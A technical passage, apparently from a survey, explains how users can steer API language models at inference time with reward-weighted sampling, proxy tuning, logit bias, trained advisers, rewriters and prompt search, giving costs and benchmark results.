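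Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, give the weight for each extension as

[reference probability / proposal probability] × [value of longer text / value of shorter text]

The value of a partial response is the average of exp(reward / beta) over the reference model's possible completions, weighted by their probability. When the reference model writes the extensions, the first ratio is 1 and the weights depend only on the values. With four particles whose weights are 1, 2, 1 and 4, the expected numbers of copies are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 2. Copying reduces variety, so *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis-Hastings steps afterward to make the copies diverge.

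The values are hard to estimate because ordinary reward models score only complete responses. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by completing the partial response. At each stage, it draws several candidates for the next block, writes several completions of each, scores the completions, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to its average exp(reward / beta). With eight blocks, four candidates per block and four completions per candidate, a 1,000-token response takes about 60,000 tokens, or $2.40. The requests within a stage can run in parallel, so this is much faster than a long QAlign chain. A small model can write the completions to save money, but the method must then correct for the difference between the two models, which again requires logprobs.

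Zhu and Lu prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a response if nothing scores the partial text. QAlign also has this exponential growth in the worst case. A trained value model makes the growth polynomial if its estimate at each step agrees with the estimates one step later to within about 1/T, where T is the number of steps. Longer responses therefore need a value model that is proportionally more accurate per step. Errors of 1/T per step compound to only a constant factor over the whole response, since (1 + 1/T)^T never exceeds 2.72.

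*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that when the value model is accurate only to within a constant factor, any algorithm that samples accurately from every possible target needs a number of queries that grows nearly with the square of the length. This answers a question open since 2010. The result holds even if the algorithm can look up the reference model's probabilities, so an API that returned logprobs would not reduce the number of queries below this bound. Particle methods already come close to the bound, and they can run most of their queries in parallel.

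### Candidates from another model or prompt

The cancellation requires the candidates to come from the reference model itself. If a cheaper model writes them, or the same model under a different prompt, the weight is

exp(reward / beta) × reference probability / candidate model's probability

and both probabilities are necessary. Leaving out the ratio changes the target. Suppose a prompt asking for clear instructions changes the router probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With beta at 1, weighting by reward alone gives A, B and C shares of 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78, while the target built on the original prompt has 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

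Weighting the new prompt's samples by reward gives the correct reward-weighted distribution for that prompt. A user who accepts the prompted model as the reference therefore doesn't need logprobs, and will need fewer samples because good responses are now more common. However, the penalty then limits drift only from the prompted model. Anyone who needs to stay close to the original behaviour, for example because an auditor tested it, can't make this substitution. Fixed sampling settings are also harmless because they only change the reference. If an API always applies top-p, the reference is the truncated model.

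The user could estimate the missing probabilities through prefill, but the overhead is large. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) shows that this overhead is polynomial in the vocabulary size and the required accuracy, but exponential in the size of the logits. Sampling at a high temperature, where the interface allows it, removes the exponential factor, but the remaining polynomial overhead is still large for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

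### Power sampling

Power sampling uses no reward model. It raises the model's own probability for each response to a power alpha and renormalises, so that likely responses become likelier still. This is the reward-weighted distribution with beta at 1 and a reward of (alpha − 1) × ln q(y). The reward is now a logprob, and the cancellation no longer helps. With QAlign's proposals, the acceptance probability would contain the factor

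[q(new response) / q(old response)]^(alpha − 1)

If alpha is 4 and the new response's logprob is 2 nats lower, this factor is e^-6, or 0.0025. A user who receives only text can't compute it.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced power sampling for language models and stresses that it differs from sampling at a low temperature. Suppose one response has probability 0.45, and two others, which both start with a different word from the first, have probability 0.275 each. If those two start with the same word, power sampling with alpha at 2 picks the most likely response 57% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 picks it only 40% of the time, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately and so favours the first word that the two less likely responses share.

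The power sampler builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens and runs 10 Metropolis-Hastings steps after each block. On the MATH500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Training with GRPO reached 78.5%. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0%, most of the gain from power sampling. On the HumanEval programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, and the GRPO model, trained only on maths, scored 53.7%. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

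Later methods are faster and get better results, but rely even more on logits. Zhou and colleagues' entropy-based cuts raised the same model's MATH500 score to 79.0%, from 73.1% with random cuts. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses entropy, skipping blocks where it is very low, and reports speedups of up to 12.6 times over the standard sampler.

For short outputs, a user can sample from integer powers with text alone. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes how, for a type of model that generates text without computing token probabilities at all. To sample from the square of the distribution, draw two responses and keep them only if they are identical. The probability of drawing the same response twice is its probability squared, so the accepted responses follow the power distribution exactly. For the power n, the user draws n responses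 at a time, and the expected number of draws is

n / Σ q(y)^n

For the router example, this is 4.3 draws when n is 2 and 29 when n is 4. A cheaper approximation draws one large batch and counts the matching pairs. If A appears three times in ten draws, B twice, and everything else once, there are three pairs of A and one of B, so the method returns A with probability 3/4. The result is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the batch grows.

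Both versions fail on long text because two long responses are almost never identical. Even if two responses that have matched so far agree on the next token 90% of the time, which is generous, squaring the distribution takes about 75,000 draws for 100 tokens and about 10^23 for 500 tokens. Matching only the final answers avoids this problem and works even when the reasoning is hidden, but it sharpens the distribution over answers instead of over complete responses. The result is close to a majority vote.

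### Without prefill

QAlign and the particle methods have to continue a response from the middle, so they need prefill, which recent Claude models don't accept. A user could instead quote the unfinished draft in the prompt and ask the model to continue it, but Faria and Smith did not test this, and their proof doesn't cover it.

Asking the model to continue a quoted draft changes the prompt, as does any instruction used in place of prefill. Suppose that, after some beginning, the model would choose a plain or a polished ending with equal probability under the original prompt, and that both endings have the same length and reward. When asked to continue a quoted draft, it writes the polished ending 80% of the time. QAlign's rule accepts every proposal in this case, so the polished ending's share rises to 80% even though the rewards are equal. The correct rule would accept a move from plain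 to polished only 25% of the time, but calculating that figure requires the probabilities of both endings under both prompts.

If the prompt quotes the draft instead of using prefill, the chain may have no target distribution that can be written down. With prefill, the continuations from every cut point come from the same distribution over whole responses. Quoting the draft creates a different prompt at each cut point, and the continuations may not be consistent with any single distribution over whole responses. The model may also repeat part of the draft, correct an earlier sentence or add a comment.

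A user can check how large the change is for short beginnings. If 300 of 1,000 ordinary responses open with the same sentence, the user can compare their continuations with 300 continuations of that sentence given as a quoted draft. A clear difference in rewards or lengths would rule out the substitute. Similar results would be only mildly reassuring, because longer beginnings never recur and so can't be checked this way. The procedure might still find good responses, but it is then a search heuristic, and the user should judge it by its results on trusted test data.

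Prefill alone would not restore the guarantee for a model with hidden reasoning. The beginning of an answer depends on the reasoning that produced it, so a correct continuation must follow from reasoning that fits that beginning. If the model reasons again before the interface inserts the old beginning, the new reasoning may not fit it.

Importance weighting, rejection sampling and Metropolis-Hastings with completely new responses avoid these problems, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Another option is to change the reference model. The user can request the response one section at a time, each in its own turn of the conversation, and treat this whole procedure as the reference. If the interface accepts earlier turns as text, the user can return to any turn and sample a new continuation from exactly the same distribution as the original. The probabilities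 then cancel at the boundaries between turns, even with hidden reasoning, provided the model reasons afresh at each turn from the visible text alone. The penalty now measures drift from the section-by-section procedure, whose responses may differ noticeably from those the model would give in a single reply.

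## Steering each token with other models' probabilities

The sampling methods above choose among the texts a model produces without changing its next-token distribution. A user who can read that distribution can also change it before drawing each token. The change comes from a second model, usually much smaller, which raises the logits of tokens that tend to lead to good responses and lowers the others, while the large model's weights stay the same. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these steering methods as an inference-time version of training on human feedback.

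### Adding a value function to the logits

The reward-weighted distribution can be written one token at a time. After any partial response, it gives each possible next token a weight of

reference probability × average of exp(reward / beta)

where the average, taken over the reference model's completions that begin with that token, is the value used in particle methods. In terms of logits, the user adds the logarithm of the average to each token's logit.

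Nobody can average over every completion, so a trained network has to predict the result from the text so far. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this network a prefix scorer and train it to predict the average reward, which they divide by beta and add to the logit. This is simpler than the exact correction but can give a different answer. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average reward is 1 for both, so controlled decoding adds the same amount to both logits. With beta at 1, the averages of exp(reward / beta) are 2.72 and 4.19, so the exact target favours the riskier token by a factor of 1.54. Mudgal and colleagues' formula is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against drift separately at each token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the usual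 objective for whole responses.

The user can train the scorer with only text by sampling responses from the large model, scoring each finished response, and training the network to predict that score from partial responses. Mudgal and colleagues' preferred version instead trains the scorer to match its own predictions one token later, averaged over the large model's next-token distribution, so it needs probabilities during training too. Applying either version token by token requires the large model's logits.

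It also takes a lot of computation, because the scorer has to evaluate every token that could come next. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) evaluates only the k most likely tokens and gives all the others the average value of those k. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also scores only the top k. If the large model has 70 billion parameters, the scorer has 1 billion and k is 20, each token takes about 1.3 times as much computation as in ordinary generation.

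In Han and colleagues' summarisation tests, GPT-4 rated their method's summaries above PPO's in 60% of comparisons and above best-of-128's in 49%, and the method used at most a sixth of best-of-128's computation. In Mudgal and colleagues' tests, token-by-token control lengthened responses efficiently when length was the reward, but did little for the harder reward of helpfulness and harmlessness. On pairs of complete responses, their scorers matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they were trained on.

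### Proxy tuning

Proxy tuning needs no scorer. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use two versions of a small model, one from before alignment training and one from after it, and apply the difference to the large model:

steered logits = large model's logits + small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

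| | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Large model's probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Small tuned model's logit | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Small untuned model's logit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference between the small models | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Steered logit | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Steered probability | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Logprobs for the whole vocabulary would work as well as logits, since adding the same number to every logit changes nothing.

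At a beta of 1, a prefix scorer that predicted average rewards of 0, 2.5 and 1 after the three tokens would give the same steered probabilities, because those values differ from one another by the same amounts as the offsets in the table. The two methods are closely related because the DPO equality from the first section turns the log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference into a reward, and the same ratio on a partial response acts as a value function. Anyone who can download both the tuned and reference versions of a small model therefore has a scorer for whatever its developers trained it to do.

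Liu and colleagues steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter versions. For the programming test, they used a version of Llama 2 trained on code as the small tuned model.

| Model | Following instructions | Grade-school maths | True and informative answers | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
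| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 85.1% | 70.7% |
| 70B, directly tuned | 90.4% | 51.8% | 79.6% | 89.2% |

The paper reports that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, averaged over five measures that include the first three columns. On maths, it closed only 53%. In programming, it barely beat the small tuned model on one benchmark and did worse on a second, at 50.6% against 53.6%. Running the small tuned model alone takes much less compute, so it is the first comparison to make.

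The user can multiply the difference by a strength factor. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter model, raising the factor made answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

Llama 2's base model had a lot of room to improve because it had received no alignment training. Commercial API models have already received a lot of it, so their gains are likely to be smaller.

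### Steering with a top-k list

Liu and colleagues also tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5. Its API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial reply, so they could steer only the first token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They trained the small model on news articles retrieved for those same questions, a more favourable test than a realistic update would be. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

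A short list can easily hold four letters, but in ordinary text it can omit tokens that matter. When Liu and colleagues' small model had learned to put four hash symbols before each final maths answer, over 99.7% of the steered model's responses did the same. A token with a probability of one in a million can become a leading candidate if the small models raise its logit by 14. It would never appear in a top-20 list, so a user with only that list could not steer towards it. Han and colleagues' shortcut for tokens outside the top k does not help, because it still uses each token's own probability. Steering with a top-k list can therefore reorder the large model's likely tokens but can't introduce very unlikely ones.

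In ordinary proxy tuning, the user trains the small model alone. A later method, consistent proxy tuning (*CPT*, 2024), includes the large model's logits in the training loss, so the small model learns to correct errors in the combined output. The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary for every training example.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) eliminate most of those requests in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*. They query the large model on about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ from one another, and fit a Gaussian process to the resulting logits. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the output for a new input from the outputs for similar inputs, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its predictions replace the large model's logits during training, unless a prediction is uncertain enough to justify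 another request.

On 11 classification and question-answering tasks, this raised the average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 55.9% to 86.9%, slightly above *CPT*'s 86.4%. It used 1.38% as many requests as *CPT* during training. Most of the improvement came from the small model, a 7-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on the same tasks, which averaged 85.3% when used alone.

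Xie and colleagues also tested a real API model, Qwen-Plus, with top-5 logprobs. The task was to answer "yes" or "no" to the question of whether one passage implies another. Fitting the Gaussian process took 31 API calls for a training set of 2,490 examples.

| Small model | Small model alone, after tuning | Combined with Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| 4B | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| 8B | 87.6% | 92.4% |
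| 14B | 92.4% | 93.5% |

Qwen-Plus scored 90.9% without help and 91.6% with ten examples in its prompt. On the 275 test questions, the best combination answered seven more correctly than Qwen-Plus alone and three more than the tuned 14-billion-parameter model alone. Differences this small could easily be chance. The figure of 31 calls covers only training. Every new answer takes another call to Qwen-Plus, and that call must return logprobs.

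For short answers like these, a user who receives only text can replace the logprobs with counts. If 100 requests about bleach and vinegar return "Yes" 67 times, "No" 24 times and "Perhaps" 9 times, multiplying each share by the small models' probability ratio gives nearly the same steered probabilities as in the table. The steered probability of "No", 0.77, has a standard error of about 0.04. This method also works for a model with hidden reasoning, as long as the answer comes from a short, known list.

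### Mismatched tokens and one request per token

Proxy tuning adds and subtracts the logits of three models for each token, so all three must divide text into the same tokens. If the large model's tokeniser splits "unsafe" into "uns" and "afe" and the small models' splits it into "un" and "safe", the small models have no logit for "uns" to add. Liu and colleagues point out that developers often publish their tokenisers even when the model is closed, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The user must still find or train a small model that uses the same tokeniser. Xie and colleagues could pair Qwen-Plus with small models from the open Qwen3 family, and the GPT-3.5 test avoided the problem because single letters are tokens in both vocabularies.

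A prefix scorer is more flexible because the user can convert each candidate token back to text and re-encode it for the scorer. Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorers on larger models without retraining them and found that they worked about as well as best-of-N. Reusing a scorer this way would help a user whose provider keeps replacing the model.

Steering every token also requires a separate request per token, because the user has to choose each token before the model can continue from it. For a 1,000-token reply to a 500-token prompt, the requests contain about a million input tokens in total. At $2 per million, these cost $2.00 without caching, compared with $0.04 for the reply itself at the output price used above. Caching would remove most of the cost, but at half a second per request, the reply would still take more than eight minutes. Steering this way also requires an interface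 that both returns logprobs and continues partial replies, and the leading commercial models of late 2026 rarely offer either.

### Logit bias in place of logprobs

If an interface accepts a logit bias, the user can change the logits without seeing them. In principle, this is enough for proxy tuning. The offsets of −1, 1.5 and 0 in the example come only from the small models, so the user can send them as the logit bias and request one token sampled from the steered distribution. The second token needs different offsets, so the user must send a new request that continues from the first token. Without prefill, this works only for answers of one token.

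For longer answers, the user can set one bias that applies at every position. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn such a vector, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. They sample many responses to each training problem, score them, and pick random positions in each response. For each token that occurs at those positions, they add up

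exp(reward / beta) / probability of the token at that position

and divide the total by the number of positions examined. The bias is the logarithm of this average, with some smoothing for rare tokens. When the reward is simply whether the answer is correct, they set the numerator to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

Dividing by the probability keeps tokens from scoring higher merely because they are common. Suppose the user examines 1,000 positions. Token A has a probability of 0.5 throughout and appears 500 times, 150 of them in correct responses. Token B has a probability of 0.01 throughout and appears 10 times, 6 of them in correct responses. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, so the method adds 0.69 more to B's logit than to A's.

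Logprobs are therefore needed to learn the vector but not to apply it. The formula uses only the probability of each sampled token, so the list of alternatives is unnecessary. A user with text-only access could instead divide by the number of times the token appeared, which gives the same 0.3 and 0.6 in this example because each token's probability never changes. In real text the probabilities do change, and a token that appears mostly in answers to easy problems would look useful when it isn't. Cohen and colleagues distinguish inserting a token from observing it for this reason, and they did not test dividing by the count.

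Their vector raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH competition problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three answers. The gain on grade-school maths was less clear. Training the model with GRPO did better. When the reward was brevity, the vector shortened Llama's average MATH response from 941 to 864 tokens, while GRPO shortened it to 466.

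The learned numbers help explain the modest gains. The accuracy vector made the end-of-text marker and mathematical formatting more likely, and made words such as "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which often begin a new exercise or a tutorial, less likely. It mostly kept the model on the current problem and helped it stop. The test prompts used a plain problem-and-answer template, which encourages a model to continue into new exercises, so a commercial chat model that already stops cleanly might gain less.

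A fixed vector applies the same correction in every context, so raising "No" by 1.5 helps with the bleach question but makes the model wrong more often when the answer is yes. Cohen and colleagues show that the vector reaches the reward-weighted distribution if the ideal correction is the same at every position, apart from a constant. This is roughly true of formatting and length but not of reasoning. Learning the vector is also expensive. They drew 64 responses per MATH problem, and at that rate 1,000 problems with 1,000-token responses would cost about $2,560 at the output price used above. All their experiments used open-weight models.

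### Choosing one block at a time

A user with neither logprobs nor logit bias can still steer a large model during generation by working with blocks of text instead of tokens, since this requires only text from the model. Mudgal and colleagues' version samples K continuations of M tokens each, scores the text so far with each continuation attached, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats until the response ends.

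For the same K, the method generates about as much text as best-of-K, but it chooses after each block instead of once at the end. With three blocks and six candidates for each, it generates 18 blocks, as much text as six complete responses, and each new block continues from the best text so far. When the reward was response length, six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete responses. If that ratio held for 1,000-token responses, the price would fall from $2.00 to $0.24.

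Long responses complicate this comparison. The KL bound from the section on best-of-N now applies to every block, so it becomes

number of blocks × (ln K − (K − 1)/K)

With six candidates per block, three blocks give a bound of 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 nats of best-of-50. But a 1,000-token response split into 32-token blocks has 32 blocks, which raises the bound to 31 nats. Keeping it near 3 nats would require three blocks of over 300 tokens each. In Mudgal and colleagues' tests on helpfulness, shorter blocks generally gave worse results for the same divergence.

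The saving also depends on how accurately the scorer can rate unfinished text. Length is easy to predict from a partial response. For helpfulness and summary quality, choosing by blocks improved on the base model but did not match best-of-K. Where the reward is hard to predict partway through, it may be better to pay for complete responses.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a scorer by scoring each partial response as its logprob under a small tuned model minus its logprob under the untuned version. For example, a partial response with a logprob of −41 under the tuned model and −46 under the untuned one scores 5. The method can keep several of the best partial responses at each stage. Because the small models score text, the user can re-encode it for them, and their tokeniser need not match the large model's. This gives a text-only user most of what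 proxy tuning offers, except that the large model still has to generate the words itself.

In one experiment, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models guided much stronger ones, although each of the pair won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. After correcting for response length, the win rate rose from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

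That OpenAI model was built to continue whatever text it received, an ability the method depends on and most current chat interfaces no longer provide. If the block is the whole response, the method becomes best-of-N with the small models as the reward model, which any interface allows. To choose more often, a user can request one part of the response per turn, as in the previous section, and pick among several versions of each part before asking for the next.

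## Trained prompts, advisers and rewriters

Token-by-token steering needs access that most commercial interfaces no longer give. A user can instead work on the text that goes into or comes out of the API model. They can search for a better prompt, or train a small open-weight model to write advice for the API model or correct its answers. This training needs logprobs and gradients only from the small model, where the user has access to them. In reinforcement learning terms, the API model is part of the environment. It receives and returns text, and a scorer turns the result into a reward.

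### Training an adviser

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train a small model, typically with 7 billion parameters, to write advice for each prompt. A training step works as follows:

1. The adviser reads the user's prompt and writes several pieces of advice.
2. The API model answers the prompt once for each piece of advice, which it sees in its context.
3. A program or a judge model scores the answers.
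4. GRPO makes the advice that led to high scores more likely.

The adviser gives advice a with probability p(a), and the API model, given that advice, returns answer y with probability q(y|a). The logprob of the pair is ln p(a) + ln q(y|a). Training changes only the adviser's weights, so the gradient of the second term is zero and the user doesn't need to know its value. The API model's probabilities still affect the average reward, but the user can estimate that average from sampled answers.

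In one test, five users each had a preferred length for reviews, between 10 and 1,000 words, which the prompt didn't mention. Before training, the adviser guessed that a user who wanted 10 words would like 500 to 600. After training, it asked for 8 to 10 words and supplied a sample review. The adviser learned the preferences only from scores, and the average reward reached 0.94 out of 1.

The table shows the harder tasks. The last column shows what happened when the same adviser, without further training, advised a stronger model.

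| Task | Model used in training | Alone | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser | Stronger model, alone → advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% → 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to reference | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Software repair, steps per task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |

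The untrained adviser cut the number of steps to 13.7, but the share of software problems solved also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the adviser brought that share back to 61.2%. The tax test had only 25 held-out cases, so its gains are imprecise. Kalamang has very few written sources, and GPT-4o mini had little knowledge of it. GPT-5 was already close to the human score of 51.6 and gained little from the advice.

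For the tax task, the adviser commented on the API model's first attempt. This makes bad advice less harmful but doubles the number of API calls per answer.

Training with 200 examples, 20 passes and 8 pieces of advice per example takes 32,000 API calls. At the output price used in earlier sections, 32,000 answers of 1,000 tokens cost $1,280, or $6,400 if each also uses 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. Asawa and colleagues put the cost of training with a frontier model at thousands of dollars, so they trained with cheap models and then switched to a frontier model.

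An adviser has to run for every prompt it comments on. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) instead trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write one prompt for a whole task, given ten of the task model's scored attempts. Training tested 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, which took about 128,000 answers from an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. At $0.04 each, those answers would have cost about $5,100.

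On a set of logic puzzles, the trained model's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 16.8 points to 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On planning problems, Claude Opus 5's prompts did better than the trained model's, scoring 58.1% compared with 46.6%. The skill carried over only partly to a benchmark not used in training, where the trained models' prompts scored 53% to 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 60%.

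### Rewriting the answer

A rewriter works on the API model's output. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on sets of three texts: a question x, an original answer o and a corrected answer c. The loss is

−ln m(c | x, o)

where m is the rewriter's probability. This is ordinary supervised training, with no reward model or sampling. The API model's probability of writing o also appears in the probability of the final answer, but it doesn't depend on the rewriter's weights, so it drops out of the loss.

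The training set had about 50,000 examples. Open-weight models wrote the original answers, and GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators corrected them. Ji and colleagues got better results by training the rewriter to copy answers unchanged before training it to correct them. The trained rewriter worked on models that had supplied none of the original answers. By Ji and colleagues' measure, the 7-billion-parameter version raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and its harmlessness by 26.9%. Claude 2's harmlessness rose by 30% on one dataset and 42% on another. The rewriter was trained without calling Claude 2, and needs one call to it for each answer it corrects.

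The weakness is that a small model writes the final answer. After rewriting, GPT-4's reliability score on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model became 6.6% less helpful on one set of harmful questions. These models date from 2023 and 2024. A 7-billion-parameter rewriter would probably do more damage to a difficult proof or program from a current frontier model, unless it had learned to leave most of the text unchanged.

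Later rewriters intervene more selectively. The corrector in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) returns an empty string when it finds no harm. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a general scheme in which one model comments on the answer and another revises it using the comments. *Stream Aligner* (2025) copies or corrects each sentence before the large model writes the next one. Correcting a mistake early keeps it from affecting the rest of the answer, but the large model has to continue from text it didn't write, which requires prefill.

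### Searching with written lessons

Prompt search trains no model. Reinforcement learning reduces a failed attempt to one number, but the attempt's text often shows what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses that text to improve the prompt. It starts with a simple prompt, runs it on a few training questions and collects the answers, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model reads these and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same questions, the method adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger validation set.

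A prompt search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to get stuck. GEPA instead chooses among the prompts that score highest on at least one validation question, and favours those that do so on many. In one task, the model had to search for documents that a first search had missed, and the starting prompt only named the input and output fields. The final prompt included instructions not to rephrase the original question, and to look for the broader region when the first document covered only a parish, or the album when it covered only a song.

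The searches used 1,839 to 7,051 attempts, mostly for validation. The average was 3,936, which would cost about $157 if each attempt were a single 1,000-token answer, but some tasks need several calls per attempt. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 65.2%.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of GRPO but replaces its numerical advantage with a written one. The model makes five attempts at each problem. When some succeed and others fail, the model summarises the attempts, explains the difference and extracts a short lesson. It then adds, edits or deletes entries in a list of lessons, which goes into the prompt for the next round.

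Three passes over 100 maths problems took 1,500 attempts, plus the calls for summaries and lessons. In total, this used 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens, which cost about $18 at DeepSeek's prices. It would cost about $340 at $2 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The lessons raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had a tool for running code, from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 one. Lessons that the model wrote without attempting any problems did not help.

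| Method | What the user ends up with | Attempts sampled in training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A small model | 32,000 | One run of the adviser, sometimes a second API call |
| Trained prompt writer | One prompt | 128,000 | A longer prompt |
| Rewriter | A small model | None from the API model | One run of the rewriter |
| GEPA | One prompt | 1,839 to 7,051 | A longer prompt |
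| Training-Free GRPO | A list of lessons | 1,500 | A longer prompt |

### Comparisons with training the model itself

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the open-weight Qwen3 8B, giving GRPO 24,000 attempts per task. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 45.2% before optimization, 54.9% with GEPA and 48.9% with GRPO. GRPO scored higher on the 2025 AIME, by 38% to 32%. Many GRPO runs use hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the result favours prompt search when attempts are scarce but may not hold when they are plentiful.

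Cai and colleagues report that their $18 method beat 32-billion-parameter models whose reinforcement learning had cost $10,000 or more. The advantage comes from the starting model, which has 671 billion parameters. On models of similar size, reinforcement learning did better. Written lessons raised Qwen3-32B from 29.1% to 33.5% on the 2024 AIME, while one of the $10,000 runs raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0%. Their comparison can still help someone choose between prompting a strong closed model and training a weaker open one, but it doesn't show that lessons can replace training.

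Advisers fall between these. When Asawa and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter adviser with a 7-billion-parameter open model, the larger model's translation score rose from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the larger model directly raised its score to 42.4, so the adviser achieved about 70% of that gain.

Prompt search had mixed results in studies from 2026. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% in a single optimisation run. The winning prompt told the model to give only the boxed answer after its reasoning, so some of the gain may come from cleaner formatting rather than better mathematics. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA barely improved small models on reasoning problems and tended to memorise its training questions. Training the prompt with reinforcement learning on a few well-chosen questions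 worked better on the reasoning problems, but GEPA did better on an instruction-following test.

The clearest failure was on an alignment problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried GEPA as an alternative to training Qwen3-8B, to make the model endorse users' actions in the same cases that people do. GEPA scored about 8,000 responses but never found an instruction that improved on the original prompt.

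Instructions can fall short because an adviser can only mix the answer distributions that the API model already has under different pieces of advice. In the router example, a prompt asking for clear instructions raised the probability of the clear answer C from 0.1 to 0.5. If that prompt and the original are the only ones available, no adviser can raise C above 0.5, although its probability under the reward-weighted distribution at a beta of 0.5 is 0.66. An adviser could avoid this limit by writing the answer for the API model to repeat, but the answer would then be only as good as the small model could produce. On MATH-500, where GPT-4o mini already had more knowledge than its adviser, Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain.

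### What a KL penalty on the adviser limits

The user can penalise the adviser for drifting from its starting point, because the penalty needs only the small model's logprobs. Whether this also limits drift in the API model's answers depends on what those answers are compared with.

Start with the answers that the API model gave with the untrained adviser. Writing p₀ for the untrained adviser, the log ratio for a piece of advice and an answer is

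ln[p(a) q(y|a) / (p₀(a) q(y|a))] = ln[p(a) / p₀(a)]

The API model's probability cancels, so the pair's KL divergence equals the adviser's. As with reasoning traces, the divergence between the answers alone is never larger than the pair's. If training moves the adviser at most 0.02 nats from its starting point, the answers also move at most 0.02 nats, however sensitive the API model is to wording.

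But adding even an untrained adviser changes the answers, and the penalty doesn't measure that change. In the tax test, adding an adviser with zero divergence from its reference lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%.

Suppose the API model, without advice, recommends a factory reset in 1% of its answers about the router. With advice, it recommends one if and only if the advice mentions one. The untrained adviser mentions factory resets half the time, and training raises this to 60%.

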